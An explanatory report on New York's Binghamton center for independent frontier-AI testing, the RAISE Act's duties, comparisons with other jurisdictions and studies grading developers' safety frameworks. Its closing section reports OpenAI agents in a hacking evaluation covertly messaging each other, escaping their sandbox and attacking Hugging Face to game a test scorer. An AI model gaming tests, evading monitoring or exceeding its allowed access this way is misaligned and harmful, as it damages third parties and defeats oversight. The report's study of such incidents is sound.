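# Independent Testing of Frontier AI at New York's Binghamton Center

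## What the center is and what New York has announced

The New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research (NYCAIRR) is a research organization at Binghamton University, a campus of the State University of New York (SUNY). Governor Kathy Hochul launched it on November 10, 2026. Its main announced task is to test the most advanced artificial intelligence systems independently of the companies that build them. Its researchers will also look for ways to make these systems safer, apply AI to scientific problems and train new specialists. More than 80 scientists at institutions around the state are due to take part, using computing power from Empire AI, New York's public-private consortium for university AI research.

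The systems in question are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A model here is the trained program itself, a very large set of numbers that a company, its developer, produces by training on text, images and other data. Because the most capable models change every few months, New York's law on them, the RAISE Act, defines frontier models by the computing power used to train them. IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, gives the threshold as more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training. A machine doing a trillion operations a second would need about three million years to perform that many.

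Developers test their own models, and much of what outsiders know about a new model's dangers comes from the developers' reports on those tests. This practice, called self-assessment here, can mislead even when no one lies. Suppose a developer tests whether its chatbot will explain how to make a nerve agent. Its staff write 1,000 questions and ask the model each one once, and it answers ten that it should have refused. The developer accurately reports a refusal rate of 99%.

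But the staff chose the test, and it tried each question only once, while a determined person could keep rewording the same question. If each new wording has a 1% chance of getting through, and the attempts are independent, someone who tries a hundred has about a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. The staff also chose which version to test. Perhaps they tested the model in March with every filter switched on, and customers got an updated one in May. The staff chose what to report, too. Maybe they ran another test with long conversations, which went badly, and decided in good faith that it was too rough to publish, so readers see only the 99%.

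Competition probably makes this worse. Transformer's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, an opinion piece in favor of the law, describes a hypothetical company that spends six months on safety testing and loses customers to a rival that spent three. The next time, the careful company also spends three months, then two, then one. The example doesn't measure how long companies actually test, but it gives a reason why careful and honest staff might not be enough.

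Hochul argued that the center was needed because the stakes are too high to "take AI companies at their word", as quoted in FingerLakes1.com's *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026). An outside tester still faces the three choices of which test to run, which version of the model to get hold of and what to publish. But it has no product to sell, and how much that helps depends on the terms it works under.

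### From the January gift to the November launch

Hochul announced funding for the center on January 21, 2026, before its launch. The money included a $30 million gift from donors led by Tom Secunda, a Binghamton alumnus and co-founder of Bloomberg LP, and a $25 million state investment. The center was then called the Center for AI Responsibility and Research, without "New York" in the name. According to SUNY's *Governor Hochul Launches the Nation's First Independent AI Research Center* (2026), the center would do basic technical research on the safety, security and transparency of AI, and Hochul stressed uses of AI in the public sector. SUNY and the university promised to begin a national search for leaders and affiliated faculty immediately.

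Over the following months, the university chose a building at 4736 Vestal Parkway as the center's temporary home while it sought state money for a permanent one. Descriptions of the center from this period have little to do with frontier models. Binghamton University's page *New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* presented it as a place for ethical AI research and a hub for the whole SUNY system. TUN's *Binghamton Launches AI Education and Ethics Hub for Public Good*, an article mostly about a teaching program, described the planned center in much the same way.

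At the November launch, the list of the center's purposes began with a different item. Spangler (2026), in *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*, reported from the governor's news release that the center would conduct "independent" testing of frontier systems, along with scientific research and the training of safety experts. "Launch" may slightly overstate what happened that day, since Hell Gate's *Can New York Rein in AI and Profit From It, Too?* (2026), published the next morning, reported that the center would start work by the new year, when the RAISE Act also takes effect.

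Two days after the announcement, the center held its first summit, an invitation-only event in Binghamton from November 12 to 14. Binghamton University's *Fall Summit* lists the intended guests as government and industry partners and researchers from SUNY and the rest of the country, from senior faculty to graduate students. The organizers wanted to lay the groundwork for joint research, training and outside partnerships. The university did not name the industry partners, so it is unclear whether any frontier developer attended.

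On November 23, Binghamton published its own account of the meeting, which Targeted News Service redistributed. According to the headline, experts gathered "to sharpen focus" for the new center, and the line beneath it credits a new co-director with the view that Binghamton is primed to lead innovation. If the headline is a fair guide, the research agenda was still taking shape after the launch. That would be normal for a university center of this age, though slightly at odds with the governor's talk of a testing institute.

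### Two interim directors and a network of researchers

The January search had not produced a permanent director by November. The center has two interim co-directors, both with senior posts at private universities. Greg Morrisett is dean and vice provost of Cornell Tech, Cornell University's campus in New York City, and a member of Cornell's computer science department. Morrisett was previously Cornell's dean of computing and information science, from 2015 to 2019, according to QS's *Greg Morrisett*. Jeannette Wing is Columbia University's executive vice president for research. Empire AI, the consortium that supplies the center's computing power, names Wing in its *Press Releases* as one of the people who helped shape it from the beginning, so Wing already knows the consortium well.

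Wing's public remarks so far are general. Keswani (2026), in *Jeannette Wing, executive vice president for research, named co-director of AI safety*, reported that Wing emphasized protecting individuals and society so that the technology "will do no harm".

Reports differ on whether the center will employ the 80 researchers. Hell Gate wrote that it will "employ" about 80 "elite scientists", quoting Hochul for the second phrase. Newsroom America's *Columbia's Jeannette Wing Named Interim Co-Director of New York's AI Safety Research* (2026), a summary of Columbia's notice, says the center will draw on the expertise of more than 80 researchers, who will work from their home institutions. FingerLakes1.com also reports that they will stay at their institutions. This account is better supported because it comes from Columbia, a participating university, and it describes something closer to a network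 than a laboratory with 80 employees.

None of these accounts gives the share of working time that members will put in, and a professor with students, grants and a teaching load might manage a day a week or much less. A network of this kind can draw on cryptographers, hardware engineers and biologists who would never all take jobs in Binghamton, but its members may find it harder to drop other work and examine a new model in the week it comes out. A core of full-time staff would make that easier, and the state plans to recruit nationally, but New York has not said how many people it will hire.

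### How testing moved to the front

The change of emphasis shows most clearly when the four research "pillars" are compared with the fields in which the state plans to recruit. Binghamton University's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Center for AI Responsibility and Research*, much of which the university wrote before the launch, lists the pillars. FingerLakes1.com reported the recruiting fields in November. The pairing below is approximate.

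| Pillar in the university's FAQ | Nearest recruiting field in November |
|---|---|
| Safety and security: AI systems behave as intended and people do not misuse them | Hardware security and privacy; biosecurity |
| Transparency and interpretability: explaining to the public how AI systems reach their results | Understanding how models work |
| Values alignment: keeping AI systems within ethical guidelines, with safeguards and fail-safes | Aligning models' behavior with intended goals |
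| Repeatable science: standards and shared datasets for trustworthy AI-assisted research | AI for scientific research |
| No counterpart | Mathematical foundations and limits of AI; formal verification; complex systems that act on their own |

The two subjects in the last row, formal verification and agents, have much more to do with the newest and most powerful models than with, say, a hospital's scheduling software. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires, rather than trying it on many cases and hoping they are typical. Agents are systems that act on their own, carrying out long tasks on a computer with little supervision.

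The subjects that appear in both versions also changed. In the FAQ, transparency is partly about public explanation and trust, whereas in November it is the technical problem of how a model works on the inside. The repeatable science pillar, which was about getting researchers who use AI to produce results that others can reproduce, became the use of AI to do science.

The FAQ also gives five examples of AI research at Binghamton. Yu Chen works on detecting AI-generated content from the digital traces it carries, Jeremy Blackburn on cyberbullying and hate speech, Thi Tran on reducing clickbait and misinformation, and Shiqi Zhang on robots, including ones that assist people with impaired vision. Only the fifth, Zhaohan Xi's research on making large AI models more secure and reliable, comes close to the November program. These are existing faculty projects, and nobody presented them as the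 center's plan of work. But they show how far Binghamton was from frontier testing when the university wrote the page, which may be why the state chose leaders from Cornell and Columbia.

By November, the plans for the center had expanded. CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026) reports that researchers there will examine whether AI systems are safe and secure, whether people can manipulate them, and whether they can produce dangerous results or compromise privacy. They will also assess developers' published safety frameworks, which explain how a company judges and limits severe risks from its models.

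The idea of testing predates November. In January, Secunda spoke of independent research that could test systems, measure their performance and explain how advanced models behave in real settings. The lead donor therefore seems to have had something like this in mind from the start, even while the university was advertising ethical AI.

The other qualification is that the examples of the center's actual work still look like academic research, although its stated purpose has clearly moved towards frontier testing. Hell Gate reported two examples from Morrisett. One is finding ways to stop AI agents from escaping their sandboxes, the sealed-off computing environments in which developers try them out. OpenAI's agents did this in July 2026, when they broke out of a security evaluation and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The other is working out how best to evaluate the guardrails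 that companies put on their models. Both are research on methods, which is needed before a test can mean much but is not the same as testing a named model and publishing a verdict on it.

### The claims to be first

New York has repeatedly described the center as a first, but in different terms. In January the governor's office called it the country's "first-ever independent AI research center at any public university". The same announcement set the goal of being the nation's "only public academic center" for basic technical research on AI safety, security and transparency. Binghamton University's own page more modestly calls it "one of the nation's first centers aimed at ethical AI research". At the launch Hochul spoke of "a first in the nation AI research institute". News 12's *New York launches first-in-the-nation AI research institute to test powerful systems* (2026) reported this as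 a claim to the first *statewide* institute. Columbia's notice likewise used the phrase "first-of-its-kind statewide effort".

The broad versions of the claim are hard to defend. The University of California, Berkeley, a public university, has had a research center devoted to AI safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, since 2016. The January claim would therefore depend heavily on the meaning of "independent", which the announcement did not define. New York's government is also not the first in the United States to take up frontier testing. Data & Society's *Our Statement on the White House's New Approach to AI Oversight* (2026), published in May, responds to a federal plan for the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to test frontier models before their release.

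The claim to be first mostly holds because it is limited to "statewide" efforts. Having a state organize researchers from many public and private universities to test frontier models appears to be new, and the university's weaker claim, "one of the first," holds either way.

### What New York has not made public

At the end of November, Binghamton University's *Press Releases from the Center of AI Responsibility and Research* listed two items on the January gift, one on the launch and one on the conference. None of the four announces a model, an agreement with a developer or a result, and neither do the news reports of the launch or the later notices about Wing. That leaves five gaps, all concerning matters that determine a tester's independence in practice.

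- The models. Hochul said that the scientists would test "the world's most powerful AI systems", but neither the governor nor the university has named one. It is also open whether the phrase takes in models that a developer uses internally and has not released.

- The terms of access. New York has announced no agreement under which a developer would give the center anything beyond what a paying customer gets. The nearest thing is a line in the FAQ that the center will collaborate with industry. Hochul told reporters at the launch that she would propose additions to the state's AI safety laws in the coming weeks, and those could in principle include a right of access. She did not say that they would.

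- The test protocol, meaning which dangers the center will test for, with what tasks, how many attempts, and what result would count as a failure. The launch plans have the center *developing* tools, measurements and standards, so it is likely that no protocol exists yet. In the nerve agent example, this is the choice between asking each question once and asking it a hundred times.

- The publication rules. The center is supposed to supply objective evidence for public policy, which implies that somebody outside it will see the findings. Whether the public will see all of them, and whether a developer may read a report first or ask for cuts, New York has not said.

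- The date of first results. Hell Gate's "by the new year" refers to the start of the center's work. Neither the state nor the university has given a date for a first finding.

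## Which developers New York's law covers, and whether they must accept testing

The RAISE Act does not require any developer to let New York State or the center test a model. It mostly requires the largest developers to disclose information. They must register with the state, publish how they handle severe risks, describe each new model they release, and report serious incidents. To run a model itself, the center will have to buy access like any other customer, download the model if it is publicly downloadable, or reach a voluntary arrangement with the developer.

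Commentary on the law from before the spring of 2026 sometimes describes duties that no longer exist, because the law has since been rewritten. The legislature passed the original in June 2025. Governor Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes with lawmakers, and signed the changes on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Her approval message, quoted by Berman and Oberfield (2025) in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, objected that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repealed the whole 2025 article and replaced it with a new one.

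### Who counts as a frontier developer

Under the amended Act, a frontier developer is a person or company that has trained, or started to train, a model above the 10^26 threshold. Fine-tuning and other later training count towards that threshold. A *large* frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Most duties and all penalties apply only to large developers. The model must have some connection with New York, but operating partly in the state is enough, and any popular chatbot does that.

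OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are far above the revenue threshold and almost certainly above the computing threshold. The second is less certain because developers seldom publish how much computing power they used, so outsiders have to estimate it. Affiliates' revenue counts, so Google DeepMind could not qualify as a small company based on its own sales alone. DIGIT, the state office that registers large frontier developers, must publish a list of those that have filed, which should soon give a more official answer.

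The law does not cover Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform that OpenAI's agents broke into, because it mainly hosts models that others have trained and the ones it trains itself are small. Companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. A bank that runs its customer service on Claude, for example, is not covered.

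A company that trains efficiently can also build a strong model itself and stay below the threshold, which is based on computation rather than capability. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model of December 2024 on 14.8 trillion tokens (fragments of words), with 37 billion of the model's parameters active for each token. At the usual rough estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of New York's threshold. DeepSeek's later models may have used more.

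The Act does not regulate the center itself as a developer. It exempts New York's accredited universities to the extent that they do academic research on AI, and it exempts Empire AI entirely.

### What covered developers must do

Much of the law depends on its narrow definition of catastrophic risk. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or what would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it. The Act leaves other harms, such as a chatbot leaking one customer's medical records, to other laws. The center's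 announced program is broader because it includes privacy.

| Duty | Who owes it | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Large frontier developers | DIGIT, which publishes the list of names |
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | The public |
| Basic facts about each new model | All frontier developers | The public |
| Summary of risk assessments for each new model | Large frontier developers | The public |
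| Summary of risks from internal use | Large frontier developers | DIGIT, in confidence |
| Critical incident report | All frontier developers | DIGIT, in confidence |

DIGIT opened its registration portal in November, and News 12 reports a deadline of January 1. After that, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current registration. The filing lists the company's business names, offices, contacts and owners, down to 5% stakes if the company is privately held, and has little to do with what its models can do. The developer must renew the registration every two years, or sooner if something material changes.

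The safety framework is the most demanding document. It must describe in detail how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, decides whether to release a model, protects unreleased weights from theft and manages the risks of models it uses internally. The developer must publish the framework and comply with it. But the developer also writes the framework, and can loosen it provided it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. A company whose model had crossed a danger threshold could apparently raise the threshold, though it would have to justify the change publicly.

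Developers must publish a transparency report before or when they release each new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller developer's report contains little more than the release date, the languages, the intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can include this information in a system card, the long document that developers often publish with a new model. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive information, but must keep the full text for five years.

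Critical safety incidents have the shortest deadline. A frontier developer must report one within 72 hours of determining that it has happened, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm, for instance a death after someone steals a model's weights. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer has considerable room to judge whether the risk meets that last condition.

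Large developers must also send DIGIT a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another agreed schedule. For the most powerful models, this may be the only specific information the state gets for a while, because a developer can use a model internally long before releasing it, and the transparency report is not due until release.

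### Penalties and who enforces them

The state attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or breaks its own framework. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A false statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. Private citizens cannot sue under the Act. DIGIT handles registration and can, after a hearing, fine an unregistered developer $1,000 a day plus the fees it owes.

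These sums are small for the companies concerned. Even for a developer that only just counts as large, $1 million is less than a day's revenue, and a year without registration would cost about $365,000 plus the fees. If the Act deters anyone, it will probably be because companies fear the embarrassment of New York suing them for allegedly misleading the public about a catastrophic risk.

A smaller frontier developer, such as a start-up that has trained a frontier model but has little revenue, must publish a short report on the model and report any incidents to DIGIT. But the penalty clause names only large frontier developers, so it is unclear what would happen if a smaller one did not comply.

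### No clause gives the state or the center a model

Two passages in the Act come close to requiring outside testing. A large developer's framework must describe how it handles "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks", and its transparency report must state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The first passage could be read as assuming some outside assessment, but the Act does not specify how much, by whom or with what access, and a developer could apparently report that no outside evaluators were involved. Even if the Act does require outside assessment, the developer chooses the evaluator and does not have to choose the center.

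A voluntary promise can become binding, though, if a developer puts it in its framework. For example, if the framework says outside experts will test every new model before release, and the developer releases a model without those tests, the attorney general can sue it for breaking the framework. The developer could avoid this by amending the framework first, but it would have to do so publicly. A developer's commitment to work with the center would therefore be stronger in its framework than in a private letter.

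The Act also removes a minor obstacle to voluntary testing. Giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it, so a developer could give the center an unreleased model without first publishing a transparency report.

According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the bill as introduced would have required large developers to hire third-party auditors, but an amendment removed this requirement before the final negotiations. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), written in the month Hochul signed the bill, still lists an annual independent audit with a published summary. MultiState traces the clause through the bill's history and is probably right about when it was removed. The discrepancy doesn't affect developers today, because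 the 2026 amendment replaced the entire article and the new one doesn't require an audit.

The state seems to have given up some access to documents as well. In the version that Davis Wright Tremaine describes, developers had to make unredacted safety protocols available to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. Under the amended Act, they only have to keep the unredacted text. Neither of the dropped clauses would have given the state a model to test, however. An auditor can check whether a company followed its procedures without testing its model.

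### DIGIT's powers, and the center's work for it

DIGIT is part of the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers in New York. Large frontier developers pay for its work on the Act, and the department sets each developer's share. DIGIT receives the confidential reports and can write rules. From January 2028, it must report every year to the governor and legislative leaders, including anonymized information on incidents and any changes it recommends to the law.

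On September 21, 2026, Hochul announced the first full-time employee of New York's AI oversight office, deputy director Marc Gilman (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Gilman, a technology lawyer who had been head of compliance at the AI security company Theta Lake, had a little over three months until enforcement began. The Act sets no size for the office. A few lawyers could check whether a company has published a framework, but they would need scientists to judge whether its safeguards against biological weapons would work.

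The center will work with DIGIT "at the state's request", according to *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University*. Its most likely task is evaluating safety frameworks, which is already part of its announced work. The Act does not mention the center, so the arrangement appears to rest on an understanding between the two public bodies, and it puts no new obligation on developers.

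It is less clear how much of DIGIT's confidential material the center could see. DIGIT may pass incident reports and summaries of internal risks to "other governmental entities". The center might qualify because Binghamton is a state university, but the center's co-directors work for private universities and its researchers will stay at their own institutions. DIGIT must also limit reports on internal use to authorized people, so New York would have to decide who is authorized before a network of 80 researchers could use those reports.

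If DIGIT wrote a rule ordering developers to hand over their models for testing, they would have a good case against it in court. DIGIT can make rules that implement the Act and consider further reporting or publication requirements, but the Act's examples of what it might add all concern information, such as follow-up reports after an incident. An order to hand over a model would go well beyond those examples. DIGIT could probably require developers to report in more detail on their own tests, such as how many times they tried each dangerous question. The attorney general can demand evidence in an investigation under other state laws, which the Act leaves intact, but that power is meant for pursuing suspected offenses and is a poor substitute for routine testing.

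### How California, Illinois and the European Union do it

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the law most similar to New York's. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes how New York's 2026 amendment brought the two closer together. Both rely on disclosure through published frameworks and transparency reports, and neither state can insist on testing a model. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical incident, compared with 72 hours in New York, and caps penalties at $1 million per violation. Unlike California's law, New York's provides for a dedicated office and fees to run it.

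Illinois goes further than New York. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, similar to the clause that New York dropped. How much the audits reveal will depend on whether the auditors test models or mostly read documents.

The European Union's AI Act comes much closer to compulsory testing. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can demand access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including access to source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can use this power only to check compliance when the documents it requested proved insufficient, or to investigate a systemic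 risk. It could in principle appoint a university center in Europe as one of its experts, giving that center legal backing that New York's lacks.

### What might change the law

Hochul's promised additions to the state's AI laws could narrow this difference, but the ideas aired so far don't address it. In September the governor said New York could look into an AI "kill switch". Spangler compares this with a bill in Congress from Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, which would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or completely shut down an AI system. Someone would have to check that such a switch works, which could become an argument for giving the state access, but Hochul has not published a design for it.

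The federal government may also resist anything New York adds. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the US attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national standard. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that federal rules already override a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these is a statute. An act of Congress can override state law (lawyers call this preemption), but a president's order cannot do so alone. The administration has to persuade a court that the state law conflicts with the Constitution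 or existing federal law.

However, pressure can lead a state to change its law without a court ruling. Colorado rewrote its AI Act in May 2026, before any court had decided the suits brought by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements".

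In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed overriding state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. The leading proposal is now the two members' FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. Those are the main subjects of New York's RAISE Act, so the bill's effect on it would depend largely on whether "new" covers duties that a state had already enacted. If New York later wanted to add an audit requirement like Illinois's, that requirement would clearly be at risk.

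The bill would not affect state procurement, so New York could perhaps gain access indirectly, by refusing to buy an AI system for its own agencies unless the developer let the center test it first.

Trahan has since shifted towards making federal law a minimum standard. An outline Trahan published on November 19 would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. New York could then probably keep its 72-hour deadline and add compulsory testing. The Democrats' takeover of the House in January improves the proposal's prospects, but the president, who has spent a year trying to limit state AI laws, would still have to sign it.

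Supporters of a single national law argue that developers cannot work under dozens of different ones. A White House official told Spangler that a "patchwork of conflicting state laws" would hurt American innovation, and that the most restrictive states should not set policy for the whole country. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, also wants one rulebook, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. The worry is reasonable in general, but New York's law is a weak example because it closely follows California's. Where the two differ, a company can usually satisfy both by meeting the stricter one. DIGIT may also accept a federal incident report instead of New York's if the federal standard is at least as strict. The patchwork argument will get stronger if Illinois's auditors, New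 York's next amendments and other states' laws impose different requirements on the same model.

EPIC's director, Alan Butler, argues that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws, and Hochul has called Trump's approach an "abdication of responsibility of epic proportions". A more practical objection is that Congress has not yet passed anything to replace the state laws. If it overrode them before agreeing on a national standard, developers could decide for themselves what to disclose to the public in the meantime.

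The center would lose less than DIGIT if that happened. Its researchers do not need a statute to test a model they have bought or downloaded, but they would have fewer official documents from developers to compare with their own results.

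## Checking developers' safety documents and incident reports

The center can start its work on frontier models without access to them, by assessing the safety frameworks that large developers must publish from January 1. It can also study public incident reports, which give some evidence of what models did when things went wrong.

### What to look for in a framework

Most frameworks consist largely of promises that, if a model turns out to have a dangerous capability, the company will put certain protections in place before going further. To review such a promise, the center's researchers would identify the risk it concerns, the result that triggers action, the test meant to detect that result, the safeguard the company will then apply, and the person who decides. They would also ask whether anyone could tell if the company broke each part. The table uses invented wording for the nerve agent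 case.

| Part of the promise | Too vague to break | Specific enough to break |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Serious misuse | Helping someone without chemistry training to make a nerve agent |
| Threshold | The model significantly increases the risk | Novices using the model complete twice as many steps of a harmless stand-in task as novices using a search engine |
| Test | Appropriate evaluations | That trial, with 100 participants, on the version due for release |
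| Safeguard | Suitable mitigations | Filters that block 99.9% of attempts by outside testers over two weeks |
| Decision | Leadership will consider the results | The head of safety must approve the release, and the chief executive cannot overrule a refusal |

A company that made the promises in the right-hand column would risk being caught breaking them, since one internal email could show that it released the model with filters that blocked only 98%. But a specific promise can still be a bad one. Twice as many steps might be far too high a threshold for a nerve agent, and it would take chemists to judge that. A company could also get a perfect record by promising very little, so Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to measure companies against outside standards as well as their own claims.

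### Two promises from real frameworks

Google DeepMind's framework covers the risk that AI will speed up AI research, perhaps faster than the company can develop safeguards. An earlier version set the threshold at progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". Zhu (2026) found in *Silent Revision*, a study of how companies change these documents, that the wording is now "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The new wording omits the 2x example and the baseline years, although the company's announcement had described its capability levels as "sharpened".

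Suppose a reviewer suspects that DeepMind has crossed this threshold without applying the safeguards it promised. Under the old wording, the reviewer would need internal records of which safeguards were in place and a measure of progress for both 2020–2024 and today, such as how fast the computing power needed to reach a fixed test score was falling. If the pace had doubled and the safeguards were missing, that would be strong evidence of a broken promise, although the "e.g." left the company some room to dispute it. Under the new wording, the same evidence would be much weaker, because DeepMind could reply that a doubling is not substantial or choose a period of faster progress for comparison. It is also unclear who would make the decision. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found no clearly identified body in the company that could halt a release independently of its executives.

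Anthropic has made a more modest promise that is much easier to check. Its Frontier Compliance Framework, which closely follows the wording of California's law, commits the company to publishing a list of changes, with justifications, within 30 days of any material update. A reviewer can tell whether Anthropic kept this promise by comparing two versions of the framework and checking that every material change was listed on time.

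The list covers four versions from December 2025 to July 2026. But Zhu found that the three earlier texts were no longer on the portal that had hosted them, so a reader can see what Anthropic says it changed but cannot verify it. The center could prevent this by saving a dated copy of every framework whenever it changes, which would cost almost nothing and require no developer's permission.

### How graders have scored the frameworks

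*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. These scores look very low partly because the criteria come from industries with decades of practice. It may be fairer to compare them with what AI companies have already agreed to do. A company that matched the best existing framework on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

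The weakest areas include some that matter most for catching a broken promise. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. Most avoided committing to major steps such as pausing development, using phrases like "may consider" instead.

For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, had seven experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, one of which is safety frameworks. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Anthropic received a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute's published grades for frameworks alone range from B- to F. The panel found that several companies had written fuller frameworks but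 that these had "weak teeth". It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models neared a danger threshold.

It is hard to tell how much the graders agreed. At SaferAI, the organization behind the 12-company study, one researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored the rest, and two more reviewed everything until few disagreements remained. The final percentages don't show how much two people scoring separately would have differed. The Future of Life Institute averages its experts' grades and keeps the individual ones confidential, so a C could be the average of seven Cs or of a mixture of Bs and Ds. SaferAI also disclosed that it had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third in its study.

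Graders also rank companies differently. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point above Google DeepMind, whereas another project, AI Lab Watch, gave DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues explain that they scored only the commitments in the frameworks, while others also counted things like published safety research. Scores also go out of date. The Stelling score for Anthropic is for a version of its framework that the company replaced in February 2026.

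Zhu's study traces 710 commitments through successive versions of companies' safety frameworks. Where companies had published some account of a revision, they didn't clearly identify 64% of the material changes. For about half of these, they named the general kind of change without saying what had changed or in which direction, and they didn't mention the rest at all. Three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Companies were less likely to announce a weakening clearly than a strengthening.

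To check the coding, Zhu had two AI models recode a sample of 50 items. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.94 and 1.00 against Zhu's codes on whether a change was material, but only about 0.6 on whether the company had announced it, which is below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. No second person coded the documents, and both models were versions of Claude, which is made by one of the companies in the study. However, on the sample the models put the share of unclear changes at 52% and 55%, close to Zhu's 58%. The exact figure is uncertain, but it seems safe to conclude that companies fail to identify a large share of their changes.

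If the center grades frameworks, it could learn from all three studies by having two people score each framework separately and publishing both sets of scores before the scorers discuss them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

A framework describes what a company intends to do, while an incident can show how its AI systems behave with real tools in an unplanned situation. The best-documented case so far is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

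KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks so that it could accurately measure how good they were at hacking. Each agent worked in a sealed environment and had to break into a practice target through one particular weakness. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be broken into that way, which they had not intended. The agents that received these targets began looking for ways to cheat.

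The main source for what happened next is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. On July 8 some agents found a way to leave each other messages, which OpenAI had meant to prevent. Over the next five days about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, and some gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the others. On July 11 hundreds of them began attacking Hugging Face, and about 700 eventually took part.

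Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. The intruders had reached five customer datasets, according to the company's statement in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

OpenAI gave the first explanation, which was that hundreds of agents had attacked another company to find the answers to the test. METR concluded that the agents were mostly trying to find out how the test was scored. They had already worked out how to produce the codes that counted as proof of success. But judging by their written reasoning, they expected the scoring program to read their logs and reject any code obtained in the wrong way. They attacked the company to get around this check, but as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set one up.

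This affects what a developer should fix. If the agents were looking for the answers, OpenAI could solve the problem by storing the answers more securely. If they were trying to fool the scorer because their tasks were impossible, the same thing could happen in any test with broken tasks, however securely the answers are stored.

### What OpenAI showed the investigators

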